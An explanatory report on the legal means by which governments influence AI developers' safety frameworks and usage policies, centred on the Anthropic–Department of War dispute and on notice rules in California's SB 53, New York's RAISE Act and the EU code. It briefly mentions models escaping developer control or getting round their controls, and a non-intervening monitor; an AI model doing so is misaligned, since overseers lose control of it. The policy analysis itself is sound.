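# How governments can compel or constrain AI developers' safety policies, and what the law requires when those policies change

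## Safety policies, usage policies and the powers a government has over them

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of the rules on how those models behave and what customers may do with them, a practice they began voluntarily. In the United States, legislatures now want to know when a company changes these rules, and the armed forces, which buy the models, do not always accept them. A government that wants a company to drop, keep or merely publish such a rule needs some legal means of influencing that company. These means vary greatly in strength, and some work in opposite directions.

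A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (DoW, the Department of Defense's name since September 2025) illustrates most of the problem. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes a family of AI models called Claude. Its terms with the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic to lift all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, replied that the department had many other vendors,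 who had never raised these concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

Anthropic needed to know whether a seller may insist on a condition that the buyer rejects, and what the buyer may do in response. The department needed to know which responses were lawful. Its options ranged from buying from another company, which nobody thought unlawful, to keeping others from dealing with Anthropic, to forcing Anthropic to supply the model without the condition. The answers depend partly on the kind of rule in dispute, and "safety policy" can mean at least four different things.

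### Framework, usage policy, contract and model

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and California law uses the term "frontier AI framework". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The statute excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a dispute over how the military may use a model falls mostly outside the framework as California defines it, although a company may promise more in its framework than the law requires.

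A usage policy sets rules for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. It bans developing weapons, as well as software for targeting or fire control. It also bans tracking people without their consent, and lists battlefield management under the same heading. An army bound by these standard terms could use Claude for little beyond office work. The policy binds customers through their contracts. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, allow use of the service only in compliance with it. An older set of commercial terms from Anthropic (2024) incorporated the policy by reference and let the company update it, so the company could change the obligations of every customer under those terms by editing one document. A customer who breaks the rules risks a warning, slower service or the loss of access.

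Anthropic's usage policy says the company may tailor restrictions to a governmental customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists factors in that judgement, including the model's suitability for the task, the agency's willingness to keep talking to the company and the degree of democratic oversight over the agency. The page gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example of a permitted exception. It also limits exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in the company's safety framework. This is one of the few places where the framework and the usage policy are connected.

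The terms that governed military work were looser than that example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 they also permitted offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. A reader of the public page would not have guessed this. The public usage policy is generally weak evidence of what a particular agency has agreed to, because the negotiated contract overrides it. Once both parties have signed, neither can ordinarily change the contract alone.

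Developers train a model to decline some requests, and they may also run filters that detect and block certain activity in real time. Signing a contract changes neither the model nor the filters. If an agency has a contract that permits every lawful use and asks for something the developer trained the model to refuse, the contract gives it a right to ask and perhaps a complaint against the supplier. But the model will keep refusing until someone adjusts the filter or trains a replacement.

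In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. By contrast, Claude Gov, the version for national security users, ran with a monitor that recorded risk scores but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The court called the usage policy for the Department of War "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

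OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made a selling point of this gap. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company accepts use for all lawful purposes, with some stated limits, but keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and checks it runs around the model. It delivers the model only through the cloud, where it can operate those filters itself, and argues that this protects better than the usage policies it claims other laboratories mainly relied on. This is a competitor's account of its own contract, but the court's findings on Claude Gov support the narrower point that a contractual limit without technical backing depends on the customer's good faith.

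Whether a restriction is written in a clause or trained into the model now matters legally. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, within the meaning of one of the exclusion statutes, by training restrictions into it, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company's motives did not matter to the majority, which said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On that reading, a developer may be legally safer with a promise on paper than with a refusal in the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), even if the technical safeguard is more dependable.

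In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) also saw this as the real disagreement. Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate and other funders. He understood the department's position to be that the government is responsible for obeying the law and does not need a vendor's code to help it do so. He thought built-in limits could still serve as a backstop, as they do in aerospace, while the Pentagon kept the final say over lawful use.

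### The routes open to a government

American law offers five main ways of acting on these rules.

- A legislature can impose a duty to publish on developers above a size that it fixes, as California did in SB 53, which also requires notice of material changes to a framework. The duty pushes in neither direction by itself, since a company may loosen its framework as freely as tighten it so long as it tells the public and gives a reason.
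- Audit or inspection normally needs a statute as well, one that names who may look inside the company and what sets off the visit, whether a date, a release or an accident. It pulls towards restriction, but if the auditor's yardstick is the company's own framework, only as far as the company has already promised to go.
- The choice of what to buy, and on what terms, belongs to the agency that has the budget and the need. It can push either way: a buyer who demands extra testing tightens a supplier's practice, and one who demands an "any lawful use" term, which overrides the supplier's usage policy, loosens it.
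- The head of an agency can exclude a supplier after a formal finding that its products pose a supply chain risk and that no milder measure is reasonably available; the Secretary of War has this power under Section 3252 for national security systems, and federal agencies have a wider one under Section 4713. An exclusion rewrites nobody's policy, but a supplier who expects one on account of its restrictions has a strong reason to drop them.
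- The President can order a company to supply, under the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, when national defence requires the goods. In the Anthropic case such an order would have aimed at less restriction, if the Act reaches the terms of a product at all and not just its place in the queue.

Publication and audit duties apply mainly to a developer's safety framework, while governments use purchasing, exclusion and compulsory supply to influence its usage policy and contracts. A company can therefore face one government that wants it to keep the promises in its framework and another that wants it to drop conditions in its usage policy or contract. It may be able to satisfy both because the demands concern different documents.

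These powers differ greatly in force. An analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". The combined measures against Anthropic were far more severe. Its direct agreement with DoW was worth up to $200 million over two years, whereas the company's evidence, which the government did not rebut, put the cost of the measures at several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. On those figures, exclusion goes beyond the ordinary commercial risk of losing a customer.

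Castro drew the same distinction. He saw nothing wrong with either side walking away from a sale, but objected to using exclusion and the DPA as leverage, because Congress meant exclusion for real vulnerabilities and the DPA for emergencies. The government's case for exclusion was DoW's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found this concern reasonable. Anyone who shares it will see little point in only declining to renew a contract, because the same model would stay in other contractors' systems.

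### Some terms from government purchasing

The firm that signs a contract with an agency is the prime contractor. A subcontractor signs with the prime contractor and has no contract with the government. AI developers are often subcontractors, or further down the chain. Since March 2025, for example, DoW has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and those partners agreed to the usage policy. A developer in this position can restrict the military's use of its product only through an intermediary. The government, in turn, can act against a developer it has no contract with by writing a prohibition into the prime contractor's contract. A standard clause in federal contracts bars contractors from providing or using excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review points out that it is unclear whether those words cover, for instance,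 a contractor's personnel software that runs on Claude.

Commercial licence terms are the conditions a vendor attaches to a product it sells to everybody. Federal agencies generally buy commercial software under the vendor's usual licence, to the extent that the licence fits federal law and the agency's needs. A private company's usage policy can therefore bind a defence ministry, but the ministry may refuse or negotiate a licence that does not meet its needs.

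Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays the contractor's costs but not the profit the contractor had hoped to make on the remaining work. Private buyers can rarely end a contract so easily. Using this right ends only that contract, and the supplier can still sell to other agencies and contractors.

Section 3252 applies only to purchases for national security systems, which are information systems used for such things as intelligence, the command of military forces or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. An AI assistant used to draft routine office letters would not normally qualify, even on a military network.

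### What a court can do about an agency's decision

A company can ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act, a court does this if the agency exceeded its legal powers, violated the Constitution, skipped a required procedure or made a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts. Judges do not consider whether the decision was wise, and they usually defer more to agencies on national security than on other subjects.

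A court that sets aside, or vacates, an agency's decision deprives it of legal effect. The court may instead remand the decision, which means sending it back to the agency to repair, and may leave it in force meanwhile. The choice depends on how serious the errors are and how much disruption vacating the decision would cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited one case in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, left a faulty decision in force because vacating it might have caused regional blackouts. It also cited three cases in which the D.C. Circuit left decisions in force because their faults were only procedural.

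Vacating an agency's decision cancels it, but does not stop officials from trying again another way. A court can prevent that with an injunction, an order that forbids them to act in a stated way. The company must show an injury that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour the order. A preliminary injunction preserves the existing situation while the case is pending, and a permanent one follows judgment.

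A company that successfully challenges an exclusion can compete for government work again, but the agency may still choose another vendor or lawfully end its existing contracts with the company. A ruling on one decision also does not settle a challenge to another made under a different statute. Section 3252 and Section 4713 define supply chain risk in different words, and a company excluded under both must successfully challenge each exclusion.

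## The first laws requiring notice of a changed safety policy (to January 2026)

Until 2026, no American law required an AI developer to tell anyone that it had changed its rules on safety or military use. Several large developers did change their rules, and the public found out only if the company announced the change or someone noticed it on the company's website.

### Policy changes without a duty of notice

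Google published AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced them with a version that had no such list. Google announced the revision in a post by senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who argued that democracies should lead in AI development. Reporters pointed out the missing list the same day.

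OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company rewrote the policy and left those words out. It kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons or hurt people. In a note on the page, OpenAI described the new version as clearer. Two days later The Intercept, a news site, reported the removal. OpenAI then said it wanted to allow national security work that suited its mission, such as its work on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

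Meta lets anyone download its Llama models under a licence whose acceptable use policy forbids military uses. In November 2024 the company announced on its news page that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta made these exceptions without changing the published ban, so someone who read only the policy would not have known about them.

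No law required notice of any of these three changes. Customers might have a contractual right to advance notice of some new terms, but most of the people protected by a ban on weapons or surveillance are not customers.

Safety frameworks were also voluntary. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and other laboratories followed. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it chose to publish a new clause saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

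The main legal constraint was general consumer protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something likely to affect what that consumer does. A company plainly risks violating Section 5 if it advertises a safeguard it has already abandoned. But a company that openly replaces its policy has described that policy accurately both before and after the change. Its old promise was deceptive only if the company never meant to keep it, which is hard to prove.

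The FTC has acted against applying changed policies to data that customers had already supplied. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading courses, promised not to rent out its customers' personal information, then amended its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC charged that applying the new policy to the old data was unfair. In February 2024 it also warned AI companies against quietly amending their terms to train models on data that customers had supplied earlier.

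This reasoning is hard to extend to a pledge about weapons. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because its maker refused military work may feel cheated when the maker starts accepting it, but she can cancel, and the company holds nothing that she gave it because of the pledge. Even when the FTC proves a first breach of Section 5, it usually obtains an order against repeating the conduct, not a fine.

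### California makes the framework compulsory

California legislated first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group to advise on a replacement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The replacement, SB 53, passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols, but the final text has no audit requirement. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the requirement to publish risk assessments of models used internally. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

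SB 53 distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about a fifth of that. The law's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

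Only a large frontier developer must have a safety framework. A start-up that trains a very large model with investors' money must make some disclosures, but it does not need a framework until the year after its revenue passes the threshold. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology will review these definitions every year, but it can only recommend that the Legislature change them.

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters. They include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, and the review of those safeguards before the developer deploys the model or uses it extensively inside the company. They also include the developer's use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased model weights,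 response to incidents and internal governance. The framework must also cover the risks of using the developer's own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the controls on it, and explain how the developer revises the framework and what prompts a revision.

SB 53 sets no capability threshold of its own and prescribes no safeguards, so two companies can both comply with frameworks of very different strictness. The California Legislature found in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The act makes publication mandatory and leaves most of the frameworks' content to the developers.

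The act does make a developer's promises enforceable, because a company that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that publishes none. This gives developers a reason to write frameworks that are hard to break, whether by being careful or by being vague. It also gives a company that expects to miss a commitment a reason to amend it first. How well the act holds developers to their commitments therefore depends a good deal on what it requires when they amend them.

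### When a developer changes its framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no change. The act's only rule on changed frameworks is that a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The act uses the term once more, in the rule for counting computing operations, but there it refers to retraining a model, which is little help in judging changes to a document. In American law, information is usually material if it would matter to a reasonable person who relies on it. By that standard, correcting a typo needs no notice. Raising or lowering the level of capability at which safeguards begin almost certainly does, because the rule covers changes that make a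 framework stricter as well as looser. Other changes are harder to classify, such as replacing "we will" with "we aim to" throughout a chapter. The developer first decides whether such a change is material, and only the state's Attorney General can challenge that decision in court under the act.

The 30 days start when the developer modifies its policy. Suppose that on 1 March a developer changes its policy so that a model must show twice as much skill at a dangerous task before the strictest safeguards apply. The developer has until 31 March to publish the new text, and by then it may have released a model under the new policy. The public learns of the change but, unlike when a federal agency changes a regulation, has no opportunity to object beforehand.

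The act also does not settle which version binds the developer during those weeks. If the company acts on the new framework while the old one is still on its website, the Attorney General could argue that the company has broken its published framework, or that leaving the old text up misled the public. A cautious company will avoid this problem by publishing the new framework on the day it adopts it.

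The act sets no standard for the justification. A company would probably comply by writing that its competitors had pulled ahead and the old safeguard had become too expensive, if those were its real reasons. It could not invent a scientific finding to explain the same decision, because the act separately bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

The developer must publish the changed framework "clearly and conspicuously", but it does not need any official's approval, and it does not have to send the framework to a state office or announce the new version. Outsiders who want to know exactly what has changed may have to keep the old version and compare the two, as The Intercept did with OpenAI's usage policy.

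### The report due at each release

SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) stressed that this requirement applies to every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold. The report must give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and a way for the public to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may include all of this in the system card, the technical document that laboratories already tend to publish with a new model.

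The report must also state "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. This is the act's only requirement that concerns the usage policy, and its effect is limited. The report is due when a developer releases a model, so changing the usage policy between releases does not by itself require a new report. Terms that a developer negotiates with one customer, such as those Anthropic agreed to for military work, are hard to describe as generally applicable.

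In January 2024, OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy. If SB 53 had been in force then, and OpenAI's models had been large enough to be covered, the company could have made this change without telling anyone. The report on its next model would have listed the remaining restrictions, but it would not have had to mention the one OpenAI had removed or give a reason.

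### Redactions, false statements and enforcement

A developer may redact parts of the documents it publishes under the act, including a revised framework and its justification, where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The act does not require it to show that text to anyone during that time. A national security redaction could hide a change that concerned the armed forces, although readers should normally be able to see that something is missing.

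The ban on false statements bars every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike in a case under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the state does not have to argue over whether consumers would have bought something else. The Attorney General has to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, and respond to the good faith defence if the company raises it.

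The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. A million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer, and a far smaller share of the leading laboratories' revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach could lead to more than one fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that releases a frontier model without a transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under the act.

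The Attorney General can act only on known breaches, and outsiders can't see an unpublished change to a framework. The company's own safety staff are the people most likely to know of one. Under SB 53, developers may not prevent employees who handle the risk of serious incidents from reporting a violation to the Attorney General, or punish them for doing so, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe the violation happened. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. These rules may matter more to enforcing the notification requirement than the size of the fine.

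A duty under SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract forbade the developer to reveal how it protects a classified installation, the developer would not have to publish that part of its framework. An "any lawful use" term does not create such a conflict, because it only widens what the buyer may do, and a company can accept one and still publish everything SB 53 requires. The exemption seems to require a direct contract with the federal government, which a developer that sells through an intermediary may not have.

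### New York copies the rule

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a stricter law. The Legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Her first signature was conditional on the amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the bill was scaled back after pressure from the technology industry, while its sponsors wanted stronger guardrails.

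The amendment replaced the original article entirely, so descriptions of the earlier text can mislead. An account on JD Supra, for example, describes a ban on deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban.

The replacement's rules on changed frameworks follow California's almost word for word. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the same annual review and allows the same 30 days to publish a material modification with a justification. It also leaves "material" undefined. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million are also the same, so a developer covered by California's rule will generally not need a second framework. New York requires slightly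 more in the framework's text, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten matters, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them.

New York's enforcement provisions differ more from California's. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions of its own and no exemption for conflicting federal contracts.

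New York also creates an office to administer the act within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contact persons, so a change to the developer's framework does not require an early renewal.

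New York's office can make rules, and the act expressly allows it to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. California's act gives no agency a comparable power. Without new legislation, the New York office could turn a duty to publish a framework into a duty to submit it to the office, but the act would still give it no power to reject the framework.

### The European Union sends the text to a regulator

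The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control, large cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it some other way. The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

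The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a changelog for every update to their frameworks, describing how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. They must then give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of its being "confirmed".

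The glossary defines a framework as confirmed once it has received the approvals required under the applicable governance procedures. In practice these are the company's own procedures, because each framework has to explain how the company will determine that an update is confirmed. The five days therefore start when the company approves the change, however long it has been discussing it. The AI Office takes no part in that decision and receives a finished document.

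This removes two of the doubts in the American rule. A signatory does not have to decide whether a change is material, because every update needs a changelog and goes to the AI Office. It also cannot withhold part of the framework from the Office. The code allows redactions in reports on individual models where national security laws that apply to the company require them, but the provision on frameworks has no such exception.

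The public sees less in the EU than in California. A signatory must publish only summaries of its framework and any updates, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out commercially sensitive material. Davis Wright Tremaine noted the same difference in reports on individual models, which are public in California but go to regulators in the EU. The AI Office can read all of a changed framework, but it may be the only outsider that does. In California, journalists and researchers can also read a changed framework, though they cannot ask for the redacted parts.

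The code also limits what changes a signatory may make, which neither American statute does. A signatory's framework must be at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. A company that loosened its framework could therefore breach the code even if it told the AI Office promptly and honestly. The code has no fixed list of required safeguards, so what meets the standard is debatable, and the standard might fall if every leading company relaxed the same safeguard. Still, it gives the regulator grounds to object to the change itself, whereas an American attorney general could object only to how the company announced it or carried it out.

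Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are no longer following it. A serious incident or a change in how the company develops its models could be such a reason. The assessment must list each departure from the framework and the reasons for it. Signatories must also disclose in the framework whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process. This requirement could cover a defence ministry pressing a developer to release a model sooner, although the drafters seem to have had ordinary consultation in mind.

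The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code has no penalties, but a company that breaches its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

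| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Material modification of the framework (undefined) | Material modification of the framework (undefined) | Any update of the framework |
| Deadline | 30 days after the modification | 30 days after the modification | Five business days after the company's own approval |
| Addressee | The public, through the developer's website | The public, through the developer's website | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where risk requires it |
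| Reasons required | Yes, a published justification | Yes, a published justification | Yes, a changelog of how and why |
| Approval required | None | None | None from the AI Office |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation, up to $3 million for each later one | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |

From 2027, a large frontier developer that offers its models in the EU, California and New York and has signed the EU code will have to meet all three sets of rules. If it adopts its looser threshold on Monday 1 March 2027 and completes its internal approval the same day, it must send the AI Office the new framework, with the reasons for the change, by 8 March. It could wait until 31 March to publish the change in California and New York. The AI Office could know of the change 23 days before the American public, and the developer could be applying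 the new threshold during that time.

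## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use (July 2025 to February 2026)

The laws on changes to safety frameworks give governments no say in the terms on which developers sell to militaries. The Department of War also could not rewrite Anthropic's usage policy, and it had been using Claude under that policy. But a large customer can make it expensive for a developer to keep a policy, and the department began trying to do this in September 2025.

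### A buyer's leverage

American procurement rules start from the seller's terms. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.212 Computer software*, agencies buy commercial software under the maker's usual licence unless it fails to "otherwise satisfy the Government's needs". They generally may not require the maker to give up rights in the software unless both sides agree. The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation had almost the same rule, in DFARS's *227.7202-1 Policy*. Since 1 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a rewritten regulation under the Department of War's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 12*. The new text, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the rule but weakens "shall" to "should" where it limits the government to the rights that the licence specifies.

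The rule protects sellers less than it seems to, because the agency decides what it needs. If it decides that it needs a model with no restrictions on lawful use, the maker's usual licence does not meet that need, and the agency can ask for a different one. The requirement of mutual agreement also gives sellers little protection, since a company that signs the contract has agreed to its terms.

The licence rule may never have governed Anthropic's main agreement with the department. Anthropic announced the agreement in July 2025 as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract Congress created to let the Pentagon deal with technology companies outside the acquisition regulation. For that agreement, the rule is better evidence of what buyers and sellers consider normal than of what bound the two sides.

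A buyer's simplest way to press a seller is to threaten to buy from someone else. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its challenge to the later exclusion, Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. How much pressure a threat to leave creates depends on the alternatives. By Anthropic's account, officials had called Claude by far the best model available, so the department would also have lost something by leaving. The sum at stake was also moderate, since $200 million over two years was a ceiling, not a guaranteed payment.

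An agency can press harder by putting the same term in every solicitation. A company that objects to the term then can't submit an acceptable bid, even if it has the better model. The department's guidance on "unbiased AI", for example, supplies standard wording for solicitations and contracts, extends compliance to subcontractors, and gives a contractor 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The agency loses competition if good suppliers stay away. But each company that accepts makes it harder for the rest to refuse, and competitors who agreed to refuse together would risk violating antitrust law.

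The Pentagon can also press Anthropic through prime contractors. The department used Claude Gov through partners who had accepted Anthropic's usage policy. If it demands that those partners allow every lawful use, they must get that right from Anthropic or find another model. Anthropic itself says the government's ordinary tools include negotiating a change to the prime contract to remove a subcontractor. Primes face some limits on the clauses they may pass down to subcontractors. Mondaq's *New Rule Seeks To Streamline DoD Commercial Product And Service Procurements* describes an earlier Pentagon rule under which primes should not add extra government clauses to subcontracts for commercial products. But that rule made exceptions for clauses that the regulations require, and the department plays a large part in writing its own regulations.

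The government also controls access to classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the department's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 it obtained approval to handle sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. That much effort gives a company a reason to stay, particularly because it can keep a facility clearance only while it has classified work. Yet a replacement supplier would also need approvals. When the department decided to drop Claude, it allowed itself up to six months to switch.

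### The negotiation up to December 2025

The July 2025 agreement came from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and covered integrating AI across the department. By then, the department's partners were already working under the looser military usage policy. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the policy's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were in force when the department granted the security clearance. The court found no sign that the department then regarded the bans as a security risk.

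The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give AI models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel. According to Anthropic, the department first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when the two sides began discussing how to put Claude on the platform. It wanted the same right for its contractors and subcontractors. The platform's size may have made one simple rule attractive, since restrictions are harder to explain to an entire department than to a small intelligence unit.

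Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two bans. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged substantive emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. The disagreement had narrowed to two uses, but the department objected in principle to a vendor setting restrictions, so shortening the list did not meet its objection.

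Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its bans. In a declaration to the court, Michael recalled the company's leaders explaining at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call Anthropic "in real time" to obtain one. He later described this as a demand for an approval role in operational decisions. Anthropic denies ever asking for such a role. A ban with exceptions is looser than one without, so the company could reasonably think it was making a concession. A military planner, though, may find the exception worse than an outright ban, because he would have to plan without knowing whether anyone at Anthropic would answer when he needed to use the tool.

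### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth then made the department's bargaining position general policy. In a 9 January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to add standard "any lawful use" language to "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days (by 8 July).

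The order covers many contracts because it sets no minimum value and makes no exception for office software or medical research. Hegseth did not define "AI services", so it is unclear whether the order covers, for example, an accounting package with a built-in chatbot. The word "any" also seems to include existing contracts, but the department would normally need the contractor's consent to add a term to those, or would have to end them and start again.

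The memorandum did not include the clause. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) noted in February that the department had not yet released the wording. In early March, Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the Pentagon was still considering measures for military contracts similar to those planned for civilian ones. So when the department threatened Anthropic in February over "all lawful uses", it was demanding a principle, and outsiders could not yet examine its standard wording. The wording matters because a clause might only let the department use whatever model the company delivers, or it might also oblige the company to remove refusals from the model.

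Other parts of the memorandum help explain why the department was impatient. Hegseth wanted vendors to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. One of his seven priority projects was to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He also wrote that moving too slowly was often more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend). Anthropic, by contrast, was arguing that its model was not reliable enough for one of the uses in dispute.

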